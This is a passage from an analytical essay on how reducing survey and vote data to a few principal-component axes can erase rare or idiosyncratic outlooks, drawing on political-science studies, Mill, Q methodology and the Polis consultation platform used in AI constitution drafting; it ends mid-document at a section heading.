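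The simulations cannot show how many real Americans the model misclassified, because nobody knows people's true types. They also do not rule out genuine centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking several questions about the same issue. The two minimum-wage questions do this on a small scale, and people the model called moderate did tend to choose the middle on them. It is still unclear how many people with middling scores are genuine centrists. Fowler and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

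Other estimates of how far ideology organises opinion are much lower than 73 percent. Broockman and Lauderdale list several between 20 and 40 percent, although these measure different things. For one of these, they cite Broockman's earlier paper as finding that one dimension explains about 30 percent of the variation in opinions, but a footnote in its 2015 manuscript gives 59 percent. The most likely reason for such a gap is that analysts sometimes report a factor's share of only the variance that the questions have in common. As a share of all the variance, 59 percent looks too high. Broockman reports an average correlation of 0.13 between answers on different issues. If every pair of the twelve issues had that correlation, the first principal component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.13)/12, or about 20 percent, of the variance.

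Answers to open-ended questions also suggest that many moderates are not centrists. Strength In Numbers (2026), a data newsletter, describes a study in which Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party and used a language model to cluster the replies. Most self-described moderates fell into left, right, affordability-focused or anti-system groups instead of centrist ones. However, people who call themselves moderate do not necessarily have middling scores, and a different clustering might have grouped them differently.

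### How much of what the axis misses is noise?

A defender of the single axis can say that it is supposed to leave out answers that don't line up with a person's ideology, because the person may have misread a question or made up an opinion on the spot. Researchers can answer this objection by asking the same people again, but not from a single survey, where a conservative who supports abortion rights looks exactly the same as one who ticked the wrong box.

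Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, did this with Broockman's data. He had surveyed 1,137 people in January 2014 and got 513 of them to answer again in late February. Their model splits each answer into three parts:

**answer = ideology + stable view on this issue + instability**

Two correlations give a rough estimate of the split. If each question has a variance of 1, the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions is the stable share of the variance, because only stable views carry over. Broockman found an average of 0.56. The correlation between answers to different questions comes from ideology alone, and he found 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 from 0.56 leaves 0.43 for stable views that ideology doesn't predict, and the remaining 0.44 of the variance is instability. The full model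 gives nearly the same split, with 14 percent for ideology, 42 percent for other stable views and 45 percent for instability, after rounding.

The noise objection is about half right, because roughly half of the variation that a one-axis summary discards is instability, which few people would want to keep. The other half is views that people still held several weeks later. The proportions differ by issue. Views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from the rest of a person's politics, while answers about unions were mostly unstable.

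Lauderdale and colleagues call all stable opinion that the axis doesn't capture "idiosyncratic", whether one person holds it or millions do. Adding a second axis raised the ideological share from 14 to 24 percent and left instability unchanged, so some of this opinion follows a pattern that many people have in common. A one-axis summary therefore loses real opinion, but their figures don't measure how much of the loss belongs to minority outlooks.

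One of their checks also casts some doubt on Broockman's count of extreme positions. When they merged all the answers on each side of the status quo, so that only the direction of a view mattered, ideology's share rose from 14 to 20 percent, and the whole increase came out of instability's share. People seem to be surer which way they want policy to move than how far, so some of those who picked an extreme position might pick a milder one next time.

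The estimates come from one set of issues and two surveys a few weeks apart. People who returned for the second survey knew somewhat more about politics than those who dropped out, which probably makes opinion look more stable than it is. The issues were also prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect more instability on obscure ones. On the other hand, someone who really changed their mind between the surveys counts as unstable. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on British panel data, concludes that opinions outside the usual ideological patterns are widespread and significantly affect people's political choices, which they should not do if they were only careless answers.

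### Careless people and rare outlooks

Noise is a much bigger problem for a rare outlook than for a common one, because people who are guessing are likely to make up a larger share of its apparent supporters. In the data of Fowler and colleagues, about 5 percent of respondents from 2016 to 2018 were inattentive. Only 12 percent of all respondents opposed body cameras for police, but 47 percent of the inattentive did, as one would expect if they were guessing. About a fifth of the apparent opposition to body cameras therefore came from people who may have had no view.

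Random guessing produces fewer false members of a group defined by answers to many questions. If 5 percent of people guess at random, about one in sixteen of them will give any particular combination of four yes-or-no answers. In a survey of 60,000 people, that makes nearly 190 false members, about three times the number of real members in a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the sample. With ten questions, the expected number of false members falls to about three. But adding questions protects only against random guessing. People who say yes to everything all give the same combination of answers, however many questions the survey asks.

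Attentive people can also be wrongly counted in the rare group after a single mistake. Suppose a fifth of respondents hold a common outlook that differs from the rare one on only one question, and one in twenty of them answers that question wrongly. These mistaken answers add 1 percent of the sample to the rare group, more than the guessers add. A summary that treated all these people as a minority with a distinct outlook would be wrong, which is a fair argument for not keeping every small pattern in the data.

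Repeating the questions removes most of these errors. Only a sixteenth of the guessers would give the same four answers again, so they would fall from 0.3 to 0.02 percent of the sample. If the slips are independent, the people who slipped once would fall from 1 to about 0.05 percent. About two-thirds of the people who really hold the outlook would give all four answers again, if they repeat each answer 90 percent of the time. Even in a group that makes up 0.3 percent of the sample, real members would outnumber false ones by nearly three to one after two rounds, compared with being outnumbered by more than four to one after the first.

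Broockman and Lauderdale recommend this kind of panel survey for judging how far individual people's views fit an ideology, and the same data would help researchers study rare outlooks. They say that no existing data set is adequate but that researchers could feasibly collect one. It would be expensive, because the questionnaire has to be long and the same people have to answer it several times.

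Repeating the questions has limits too, because it can't expose someone who lies the same way each time or a computer program that always answers as the same invented character. It may also penalise people who are still working out an unusual position and so answer less consistently than those who follow a party. A follow-up interview can help in both cases, because the researcher can ask how the answers fit together. A devout person who thinks abortion is justifiable may have a good explanation, but someone who wanted to abolish the minimum wage and also raise it to 15 dollars would probably struggle to give one.

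### When groups connect their beliefs differently

The people the axis has missed so far hold different views from the majority. The axis can also misdescribe a group whose average views exactly match everyone else's, because beliefs that go together for the majority may not go together for that group.

Suppose a survey asks about religion and economic redistribution. Among nine-tenths of the population, devoutness and opposition to redistribution have a correlation of 0.6. Among the other tenth, whose religious tradition emphasises duties to the poor, the correlation is −0.6, so devout people tend to favour redistribution. Both groups have the same mix of devout and secular people and the same average on each question. The distance δ between them is zero, so by the earlier formula the smaller group adds no between-group variance.

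In the pooled data, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the first axis runs from secular and pro-redistribution to devout and anti-redistribution. This axis explains 74 percent of the variance overall and 80 percent among the majority, but only 20 percent among the minority, whose views vary mostly along the discarded axis. If the groups were equal in size, the pooled correlation would be zero and PCA would find no leading axis, even though a single axis, a different one in each group, would explain 80 percent of the variance within that group.

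Lauderdale and colleagues found a milder version of this. They divided their respondents into those with high and low political knowledge and estimated a separate axis for each half. Ideology accounted for 23 percent of the variation among the more knowledgeable and 12 percent among the less knowledgeable. The axes also differed. Views on guns and unions were the best guide to a person's other views in the low-knowledge half, but among the worst in the high-knowledge half. The separate axes explained an average of 17.5 percent of the variation, compared with 14 percent for a single shared axis. One would expect this if a shared axis fits both groups imperfectly, though the difference is small and some of it could be due to chance.

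Broockman had also asked a sample of state legislators about the same issues. Lauderdale and colleagues estimate that ideology explains 55 percent of the variation in the legislators' positions, compared with 15 percent among citizens. A legislator who is to the left of the Democratic Party on one issue is usually to its left on most others. An axis that describes politicians well can therefore describe the people they represent poorly. The legislators were a convenience sample, but the gap is large, and earlier research had found the same difference between elites and the public.

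Researchers who want to find these differences have to look before they settle on a shared set of axes. Fowler and colleagues cite the sociologists Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg, who argued in 2014 that respondents' answers follow considerably different patterns. If the analyst estimates the axes from the whole sample, a minority whose beliefs connect differently will show up only as people whose answers fit the axes badly, and the analyst can easily mistake that for carelessness.

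### What national averages remove

Comparisons between countries often lose more, because researchers average the answers by country before they look for axes. The total variation in an international survey is the sum of the variation between country averages and the variation of people around their own country's average. Averaging removes the second part entirely, so the 71 percent that Inglehart and Welzel's two axes explain is a share of only the variation between countries.

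For any single question, averaging by country usually removes most of the variation. Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question in many countries of equal size, and national support ranges evenly from 30 to 70 percent, which most people would regard as a big international difference. About 95 percent of the variation is then within countries rather than between them. Even if support ranged evenly from 10 to 90 percent, 79 percent of the variation would be within countries. Inglehart and Welzel claim that countries differ more than people within a country do, but that claim is about scores on their two axes, not answers to single questions.

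Averaging by country is especially likely to hide a minority spread across many countries. If a group makes up a share p of a country's people, and its average views differ from everyone else's by δ, it moves that country's average by pδ. A group that is 1 percent of every country moves every average by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences between countries, however unusual its views are. If the group is instead absent from half the countries and makes up 2 percent of the rest, it is still 1 percent of people overall. It then adds 0.0099‖δ‖² of variance to the individual data but only 0.0001‖δ‖² to the variance between country averages, about a hundredth as much.

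*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) makes a related criticism of research on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. The theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values, such as stimulation and hedonism, next to each other and conflicting ones, such as stimulation and tradition, on opposite sides. Researchers usually describe a culture by averaging people's ratings of each value, which treats the culture as a "fictitious middle individual". This individual may resemble nobody who lives there, for example when a country is split between fervent and indifferent believers.

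The paper also claims that averaging reduces the data to a single dimension. This seems overstated, since ten averages are still ten numbers. The more serious loss is that averages don't show which values occur together in the same person.

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* proposes comparing countries by how common each type of value profile is, instead of by averages. Schwartz's circle implies ten ideal rankings, one for each value that a person might put first. For example, someone who puts stimulation first should rank hedonism and self-direction next and put tradition, conformity and security last. The researchers correlate each person's ranking with all ten and assign the person to the best match if the correlation is at least 0.5.

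This method distinguishes a divided country from a lukewarm one. But anyone whose ranking does not correlate at 0.5 or more with any of the ten goes into an eleventh, unclassified group, whose members the paper describes as having an "arbitrarily erratic" structure of values. Some of them no doubt answered carelessly. Others may have a stable outlook that combines values on opposite sides of the circle, and a single survey isn't enough to tell the two groups apart. A minority with an unusual combination of values could therefore avoid being averaged away but still be classed as erratic.

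### People who never enter the table

Some outlooks are missing from the data before anyone calculates an average or an axis. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of the population has about a 32 percent chance of having no members in a random sample of 1,137 people, the size of Broockman's first round. In a random sample of 513, the number who returned for the second round, the chance is about 60 percent. Surveying the same people again is the best way to confirm that a rare outlook is real, but some people drop out between rounds, and the smaller sample is more likely to miss that outlook.

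Real samples are rarely random in the way this calculation assumes. Household surveys miss people in prison or without a fixed address, and people who don't speak any of the questionnaire's languages can't answer it. Members of a persecuted religious or political minority may refuse to take part or may hide their views. If a group's members are half as likely as others to respond, its share of the sample and the variance it adds will both be about half what they should be. By the scaling in the previous section, PCA would need a sample about four times as large to detect the group.

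Pollsters correct for some of this by weighting, which means counting respondents from under-represented groups more heavily. That works if the survey records who belongs to the group, as it usually does for age or education. If nobody has thought to ask about an outlook, pollsters can't weight by it, and weighting by age and education will restore its true share only if the people who hold it respond at the same rate as others of the same age and education. Weighting also can't help a group with no members in the sample. To include such a group, researchers have to recruit its members deliberately, so they must already know that it exists and where to find them.

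## Does the variance an outlook explains say anything about its moral weight?

Few researchers would claim that an outlook matters more because it explains more variance. But anyone who reduces people's answers to a few axes, and then relies on those axes to decide how to treat people or how an AI system should behave, acts as if it did. The argument against doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

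1. Truncation keeps the directions in which people's answers vary most and discards the rest.
2. How much variance an outlook adds depends on how many people hold it, how far their answers lie from everyone else's, which questions the survey asks and on what scales, and how closely the answers go together.
3. None of those facts settles how much the outlook ought to count.
4. A decision that relies only on the truncated summary gives a discarded outlook no weight.
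5. Such a decision therefore denies some outlooks any weight for reasons that don't settle how much they ought to count.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of truncation, and premise 2 follows from the arithmetic of the ten people in a thousand. The other two premises need more defence.

Premise 4 is not quite true. PCA stores the average answer to each question separately and adds it back when rebuilding people's answers. The ten people have pulled those averages slightly towards themselves, so in the rebuilt table each of the thousand people holds about a hundredth of the outlook and nobody holds it fully. If a government set a tax at the average of the rates people named, it would choose the same rate from the rebuilt answers as from the real ones, and the ten would keep their small influence. They lose it when the decision depends on what individuals think, as in a vote or a search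 for a compromise that nobody strongly rejects. A vote based on the rebuilt answers would count the ten as siding with the average respondent, which is worse for them than abstaining.

The premise also depends on how people use the summary. Inglehart and Welzel drew their map to compare countries, which takes nothing away from anyone. The problem arises when someone assumes the same two axes describe what a policy or a machine should respect.

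Premise 3 is the more disputable, because the number of people affected does matter in some decisions. If a thousand people need one bridge and ten need another, that is a good reason to build the first bridge first. But the variance, p(1 − p)‖δ‖², is the same for a group of 1 percent as for a group of 99 percent, because it depends on the gap between the two sides but not on which side is larger. In a population of 1,000, if low variance along an axis were a reason to ignore the 10 people at one end, it would be an equally good reason to ignore the 990 at the other.

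How many people hold a view can also be evidence of whether it is right. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if each person independently has a better than even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of a large group is almost certainly correct. By that reasoning, a view that 1 percent hold is probably wrong. But the theorem assumes that people judge independently, and most people pick up many of their moral opinions from family, church or party. The philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that the same causes that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. If a thousand people learned a view from the same source, their agreement is closer in weight to one person's judgment than to a thousand independent ones. Rarity is therefore some evidence against a view if people reached their opinions separately,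 and much weaker evidence if they didn't. Judging the strength of that evidence requires knowing how many people hold the view and how they came to hold it, and the variance explained shows neither.

### Where variance and moral weight come apart

The effect of group size is the easiest to see. If the ten people persuaded 490 others to join them, their outlook would add 25 times as much variance, but if they then persuaded everyone else, it would add none. The outlook and the reasons for and against it would not change.

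PCA therefore can't detect values that everyone shares. A yes-or-no question on which 98 percent agree has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, against a maximum of 0.25 for an even split. If all respondents agree that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, the variance is zero. Standardising doesn't help, because an analyst can't divide by a standard deviation of zero and has to leave the question out. The question with 98 percent agreement can be standardised, but the variance it gains only separates the 2 percent from the rest, so any axis it produces describes the dissenters rather than the value the others share.

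In PCA's defence, the averages still contain the consensus, and anyone who rebuilds people's answers from the averages and the axes will recover it exactly. But people often read the axes alone as a list of what people value. They then miss the consensus, because axes that map how cultures differ can't show what all those cultures have in common, however important it is.

Mill thought that human well-being might almost be measured by the number and gravity of the truths that nobody disputes any longer. If he was right, some of the most valuable things in a society's moral outlook have no variance. If three surveys of one country, each a century apart, had found 1, 50 and then 99 percent of people agreeing that slavery is wrong, the variance in their answers would have risen from 0.0099 to 0.25 and fallen back to 0.0099. Slavery was equally wrong at all three times, so the variance would have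 reflected only how divided people were about it.

Variance also depends on choices the researchers make. Standardising six rarely endorsed questions gave the ten people a larger axis than the economic one, and adding questions on a topic has a similar effect. Five standardised questions about religion that all correlate at 0.5 produce an axis with a variance of 3. With ten such questions the variance rises to 5.5, even though the respondents are no more devout and religion is no more important.

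The political scientist Steven Brown considered this a general problem. *The Importance of Factors in Q Methodology* (Brown, 1978) points out that researchers don't sample traits at random, even when they sample people at random. The size of a factor therefore depends less on reality than on what the researcher was inclined to ask.

Finally, a PCA axis explains more variance when it combines views that correlate with each other. Suppose a survey has six questions on religion, five on economics and one on cruelty to animals. Within each of the first two topics every pair of answers correlates at 0.5, and otherwise the answers are unrelated. The religious axis then explains 29 percent of the variance, the economic axis 25 percent and the animal question 8 percent. An analyst who keeps two axes will reconstruct every respondent as holding the average view on cruelty to animals, even if the population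 is evenly split. So a view can be lost without belonging to a minority, because it doesn't help to predict any others. In the American data that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, views on immigration and marijuana hardly helped to predict other views.

A view connected to many of a person's other views is sometimes more central to their outlook, which could be a reason to give it more weight. But views can also correlate across a population because parties and churches bundle issues together, and a conviction that someone reached without a party's help may be the one they have thought about most carefully.

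### Small components that turned out to matter

Statisticians met a version of this mistake long ago. When they have many overlapping variables with which to predict something, they often replace the variables with principal components and use those instead. By the early 1980s several textbooks and articles recommended dropping the components with the least variance, on the assumption that they would be little use for prediction. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, collected four examples in which that advice would have gone wrong:

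| Prediction | Small components that helped | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | The last | 0.4% |
| Start date of the monsoon | The last of ten, among others | Under 1% |
| A chemical engineering problem | The eighth of nine, among others | 0.06% |
| An economic problem | The fourth and fifth of six | 0.25% and 0.04% |

In the cloud example, the air temperature at the surface and the dew point (the temperature at which that air would be saturated with water vapour) tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies a great deal and their difference very little. But the difference indicates how humid the air is, and the height of the clouds depends on humidity. In the Cardiff data for 1966 to 1973, the component with the least variance was roughly this difference, and it was easily the best predictor of cloud height. Person C, who is devout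 but thinks abortion justifiable, is in the same position, because the retained axis records the sum of C's two answers and everything distinctive about C is in their difference.

Jolliffe chose his examples to refute a rule, so they don't show how often small components matter, although he suspected that such cases were fairly common. He also mentions two older examples, long the best known, in which the original analysts found only the larger components useful. Small components call for caution because their effects are harder to estimate, though not necessarily small. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, an analyst needs about a hundred times as much data to estimate its effect equally well.

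Jolliffe's examples show that a component can explain little variance and still matter, but they don't help anyone identify which small components in value data deserve attention. Jolliffe could check each component against the height of the clouds, and there is no comparable measurement of moral truth to check an outlook against.

A second precedent is Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson developed to study points of view. Each participant ranks a set of statements, and the analyst looks for participants who ranked them alike. Each factor is a shared viewpoint, and its eigenvalue depends largely on how many participants share it.

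Brown's main example is a psychiatric ward where 13 staff ranked 50 statements. The analysis found four viewpoints, which accounted for 27.2, 16.1, 11.4 and 7.5 percent of the variance. The smallest belonged to one person, the physician in charge. Its eigenvalue was 0.97, so the usual rule of keeping only viewpoints with eigenvalues above one would have removed it. The physician strongly agreed that a ward needs order and was neutral about staff sharing decisions equally. Those with the most common viewpoint, including the psychologists, strongly favoured sharing decisions and tended to reject the statement about order. Since the physician's decisions were final, Brown considered his viewpoint politically the most important of the four.

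Brown's example shows that importance and variance can differ, but importance here means power, which is not moral weight either. None of the 13 participants was a patient, so patients' views could not add any variance, even though patients probably had more at stake than anyone in how the staff ran the ward.

Researchers who use Q methodology still need a way to decide which factors to keep. *Loadings based factor retention criteria and some new alternatives* (2016) lists one test, which it attributes to Brown's *Political Subjectivity* (1980), that requires at least two participants to be significantly associated with the factor. A viewpoint that only two people share could pass, but the physician's factor would fail, so Brown kept it for what it explained about the ward. *Retention criteria*, a draft on the same subject, agrees that a viewpoint is no less interesting because fewer people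 share it, but defends statistical rules as a way to avoid mistaking noise for a viewpoint. Both positions are reasonable, because a statistical rule is meant to help decide whether a viewpoint is really there, not how much it matters.

### The chance that a rare outlook is right

The best-known reason for protecting a rare opinion, even one that explains little variance, is that it may be true. Mill wrote that if everyone but one person agreed, "mankind would be no more justified in silencing that one person" than that person would be in silencing mankind. He conceded that if silencing an opinion injured only those who held it, the number of people injured would make some difference. But he thought it mainly harmed everyone else, including later generations, who lose the chance to correct a mistake. The number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to the size of that loss.

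Mill thought it more common for each side to have part of the truth. On large practical questions, such as how to balance liberty against discipline, he thought the minority side deserved encouragement as well as tolerance, since it usually stood for "the neglected interests". This argument goes further than his argument about silencing, and it is weaker. A minority may hold the neglected part of the truth, but it may also be small because people have considered its view and found little merit in it.

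Early opposition to slavery is a historical example. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and presented it to their local Quaker meeting. The meeting referred it to higher Quaker bodies, which declined to act. The main Quaker body in the region did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. Reducing a 1688 survey of the colony's settlers to its leading axes would very probably have placed the four protesters according to their other opinions and lost their view of slavery.

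However, their view was rare only among the people such a survey would have reached. Enslaved people had the strongest reasons to object to slavery, and there were far more than four of them. If the researchers had included them, opposition to slavery might have been common enough to form its own axis. So the example shows both that a true view can be neglected and that the results depend on who is surveyed.

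People remember the Germantown protest because it turned out to be right, and they have forgotten most of the other unusual opinions of 1688. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the moral views almost everyone now accepts were once rare, and that 4,000 other rare views from the same centuries never became widely accepted. Only about 1 in 200 of the rare views would then have succeeded. Nobody knows the real numbers, but it is hard to believe that most rare views are correct. Wide acceptance does not prove a view correct either, and Mill expected future ages to reject many opinions that were common in his own.

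An outlook with a small chance of being right can still deserve some attention if considering it takes little effort and ignoring it would be a grave mistake if it were right. Mill accepts that people must act on the opinions they have, and says they are entitled to do so as long as others remain free to contest those opinions. His argument therefore supports keeping a rare outlook on record, letting decision-makers see it and asking its holders for their reasons, but not acting on it or giving it more weight than those reasons deserve.

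Mill feared the "quiet suppression" of half the truth more than open conflict between the two halves. A summary that drops an axis can contribute to that suppression without anyone intending it, even though the ten people remain free to publish their views. An official who reads only the two-axis chart can't be persuaded by an outlook that the chart omits. Restoring the missing axis would only partly help, since value data record what people think and not why. A full table of answers from 1688 would have shown that four men opposed slavery, but not the reasons they gave in their protest.

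### The people who hold it

People may have a claim to be heard even if their outlook is mistaken. This claim rests on equal regard for people, which means that nobody's answers should count for less merely because few others gave the same ones.

Counting everyone equally does not entitle a small group to more than its share. A view held by 1 percent of people may deserve 1 percent of the weight, and it will lose a yes-or-no vote anyway. Whether the group is owed a proportional share of the outcome is a separate question. But someone who loses a vote still took part in it, and their vote might have decided a closer contest. Truncation gives a minority view no weight and records its holders as supporters of something else. In the example of the ten people, the cut-off is more at fault than the variance. Their outlook contributed about 0.85 percent of the variance, close to their 1 percent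 share of the respondents, and truncation reduced this to zero.

Some groups have a stronger claim because a decision affects them more. Suppose a town asks its residents to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is to put ramps on public buildings. A wheelchair user and a sympathetic neighbour both answer 10, but only the wheelchair user would be unable to get in without ramps. Survey scales usually measure how much people agree with something, so neither the answers nor the variance calculated from them shows who has most to lose.

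LaCroix (2026) raises the same concern about AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which separates the question of whose interests count from whether a system has the right objective and whether people can see what it is doing. A system could perform well and transparently but still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. His example is predictive policing, where the communities the software affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often this happens, but he gives a reason why correctly adding up everyone's answers can still be unfair.

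High stakes can justify giving a group more weight than its numbers would, but only for the interests at stake, not for everything the group believes. A wheelchair user has a special claim about ramps but not about foreign policy. A person with a rare philosophical view may have no personal stake in it, in which case only the view's merits can justify giving it extra weight. Claims of high stakes also need evidence beyond how strongly people say they feel, because otherwise any group could gain influence by exaggerating.

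### Losses that are hard to undo

Discarding an outlook may also be hard to reverse, which is another reason for caution. In the statistical sense, whether it can be reversed depends on what the researchers keep. If they save only each person's position on two axes, no later analyst can recover the other 98 dimensions of a 100-question survey. If they also save the original answers, anyone can redo the analysis. For 1,000 people, those answers are a table of only 100,000 numbers, so there is rarely a good excuse for not storing them, apart from protecting the respondents' privacy.

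The loss is harder to reverse when a summary influences later research or how people think. Researchers may drop questions that don't load on the established axes, as Inglehart and Welzel did when they cut their list to ten, and later surveys then can't detect the outlooks those questions would have revealed. People may also come to think of the retained axes as the only positions available. Mill denied that truth always wins in the end. He noted that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and been put down each time. He thought a true opinion's only advantage was that people would tend to rediscover it, possibly centuries later.

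AI systems could make this kind of loss more lasting. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which urges developers to align AI to people's aspirations instead of their flaws, argues that a society's values and institutions sustain each other. It predicts that an AI system trained on prevailing preferences would help entrench them by expressing them fluently and on a huge scale. The paper supports the general mechanism with historical and economic research, such as evidence that the slave trade still affects trust in parts of Africa, but it doesn't test the prediction about AI.

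The risk of irreversible loss is a reason to keep the original data, repeat neglected questions in later surveys and postpone decisions that would permanently settle the matter. It doesn't show that anyone should act on a rare outlook now, because adopting a mistaken one may be just as hard to undo.

### Cruel outlooks and a moral floor

All these reasons for attending to rare outlooks seem at first to apply to cruel ones too. Someone who thinks it acceptable to torture prisoners for amusement also holds a minority outlook, but it would be absurd to call its omission from a summary a moral loss in the same sense. Any proposal to protect rare outlooks therefore needs a moral floor, a limit on which outlooks may influence what anyone does.

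Truncation removes outlooks that few people hold, but it does not reliably remove cruel ones, because cruelty is often common. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly. They also cite World Values Survey data in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. A yes-or-no question that 30 percent of people answer with yes has a variance of 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. Truncation would be more likely to keep such a view than to remove it, while discarding many harmless views that few people hold.

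Kazeev and Phan conclude that counting preferences can't establish a floor. They propose one with competence as the objective and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how an AI system may pursue it. They say each part is tested against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably and to everyone. Above the floor, they want systems to adapt to the many value differences that no external test can settle.

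They are right that a floor needs a justification other than frequency, but at one point they appeal to frequency themselves, recommending their goals partly because these are already widely accepted across cultures. Their better argument is that almost any set of goals needs accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to succeed.

That argument has an awkward consequence, because users' goals can be cruel. A parent who wants obedience above everything else could get accurate, honest and competent advice on how to frighten a child, and Kazeev and Phan note that physical punishment at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. They could reply that such punishment measurably harms children's development, but they also say that the user's goal determines which results count. Similarly, they want the floor to rule out misogyny, but they say elsewhere that views on gender roles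 have no external benchmark. Their floor is a good defence against falsehood and corruption, but it seems to need an additional moral principle to rule out cruelty.

Equal regard for persons is a plausible basis for excluding some outlooks. People with a rare outlook can ask for a hearing because they count as much as anyone else. If their outlook denies other people the same standing, they can't use that principle to claim a say in how those people are treated. This justification doesn't depend on how many people hold an outlook. It would exclude the defence of slavery even where almost everyone accepted it, and it would not exclude the four protesters in Germantown. Some people reject equal regard, and no argument is likely to persuade all of them, but a principle that everyone already accepted would exclude little.

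A floor also needs protection against the mistakes of the people who set it. In Mill's examples, decent people thought they were defending one. He believed that the Athenians who condemned Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young sincerely found him guilty, and that the emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered among the best men of his age, persecuted Christians out of a sense of duty. Lawfulness is a particularly risky part of a floor, since people who helped slaves escape often broke the law. Kazeev and Phan say that their standard concerns how predictably rules apply and does not treat every statute as just, and they propose publishing the floor with its reasons so that others can challenge it. It is probably safest to apply the floor to actions and not to records. Researchers can keep a cruel outlook in the data without letting it guide any decision, and they may need to keep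 it to know how many people hold it.

The conclusion in line 5 therefore holds for decisions that depend on individual people's views, but it does not show that a discarded outlook deserved weight. Low variance is not evidence against an outlook, since a view that everyone shares has the least variance. But most rare views are probably not neglected truths, so rarity doesn't count in an outlook's favor. Anyone who wants to leave an outlook out has to show that it is noise, mistaken or harmful. Giving it weight also requires an argument, based on the reasons for it or on what its holders stand to lose.

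## Where does this compression enter the rules and tests made for AI systems?

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, drafted rules for a language model using a summary of people's votes reduced to a few dimensions. The social network X uses a similar summary to choose which user-written corrections appear under posts, and researchers use Inglehart and Welzel's map to judge how well language models fit different cultures. Minority worldviews can be lost in all three cases, but the reduction to a few dimensions is often not the main cause.

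### Polis

Polis is an open-source platform for consulting large numbers of people, best known for a Taiwanese consultation on how to regulate Uber. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements for others to vote on. The resulting table of votes is mostly empty.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, used the source code and the records of 119 consultations to work out what the software does with this table. The software blanks out statements that the organiser has rejected and uses PCA to place each participant on two axes. It then sorts participants by position into two to five groups using k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.

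Organisers can then rank statements by their support across the groups. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the formula, which comes from Polis's developers:

**consensus score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …**

The shares are estimates, since few people vote on every statement. Because the formula multiplies them, one strongly opposed group, however small, can give a statement a low score. Huang and colleagues value this as protection against the "tyranny of the majority".

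But the formula protects only groups that the software has found. Suppose Polis divides 1,000 participants into groups of 650 and 350, and ten people reject a statement that 95 percent of everyone else supports. If all ten are in the smaller group, they lower the statement's score from 0.90 to 0.88. If Polis had put them in a third group, the score would have fallen to about zero. A veto for ten people in a thousand would be hard to defend, but whether they get one depends on their position on two axes, which has little to do with whether their objection is a good one.

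In practice, Polis would rarely show people with a minority outlook as a separate group. The median consultation in Gelauff's data had 332 participants, so an outlook held by 1 percent of them would have about three holders. Polis reported only two groups in 75 percent of cases. If the outlook is perpendicular to both axes, its holders land near the centre of the chart, and k-means assigns them to whichever large group is nearer. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that PCA was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own group.

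The number of groups Polis finds depends partly on when votes arrive, because it updates its results as they come in, starting each time from its previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number rose in 33 of 112 consultations and fell in nine. He doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. Polis can also find more groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which it found five.

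The two axes also affect which statements people see. Since 2018, the software has given priority to statements that many people agree with and that lie far from the centre of the two-axis chart, except between early 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave all statements equal priority. If two statements are equally far from the centre and have ten votes each, one that every voter supported has 121 times the priority of one that every voter rejected. A statement that divides people along a discarded axis lies near the centre, so fewer people see it and the software collects fewer of the votes that might reveal the division.

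Missing votes cause a related problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a common solution: inferring how people would have voted from their positions on the reduced axes. If someone's distinctive views lie off those axes, this method would give them the likely votes of people who don't share those views.

Views can also be lost before PCA is applied, because organisers decide whom to invite and which statements to accept. In Gelauff's data, they rejected about 45 percent of the roughly 37,000 submitted statements. A few large consultations account for much of that figure, and many rejected statements were probably duplicates or nonsense. But if an organiser rejects the only statement that expresses a rare outlook, that outlook will be missing from any later analysis.

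Polis's developers justify their method partly by the gaps in the table, which are unavoidable when participants keep adding statements. Nobody seems to have measured how often the method loses an outlook that few participants hold. The nearest evidence is a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a rival method, based on the mathematics of voting, than by Polis's summary. That result is for participants in general, not specifically for those with minority outlooks.

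### Collective Constitutional AI

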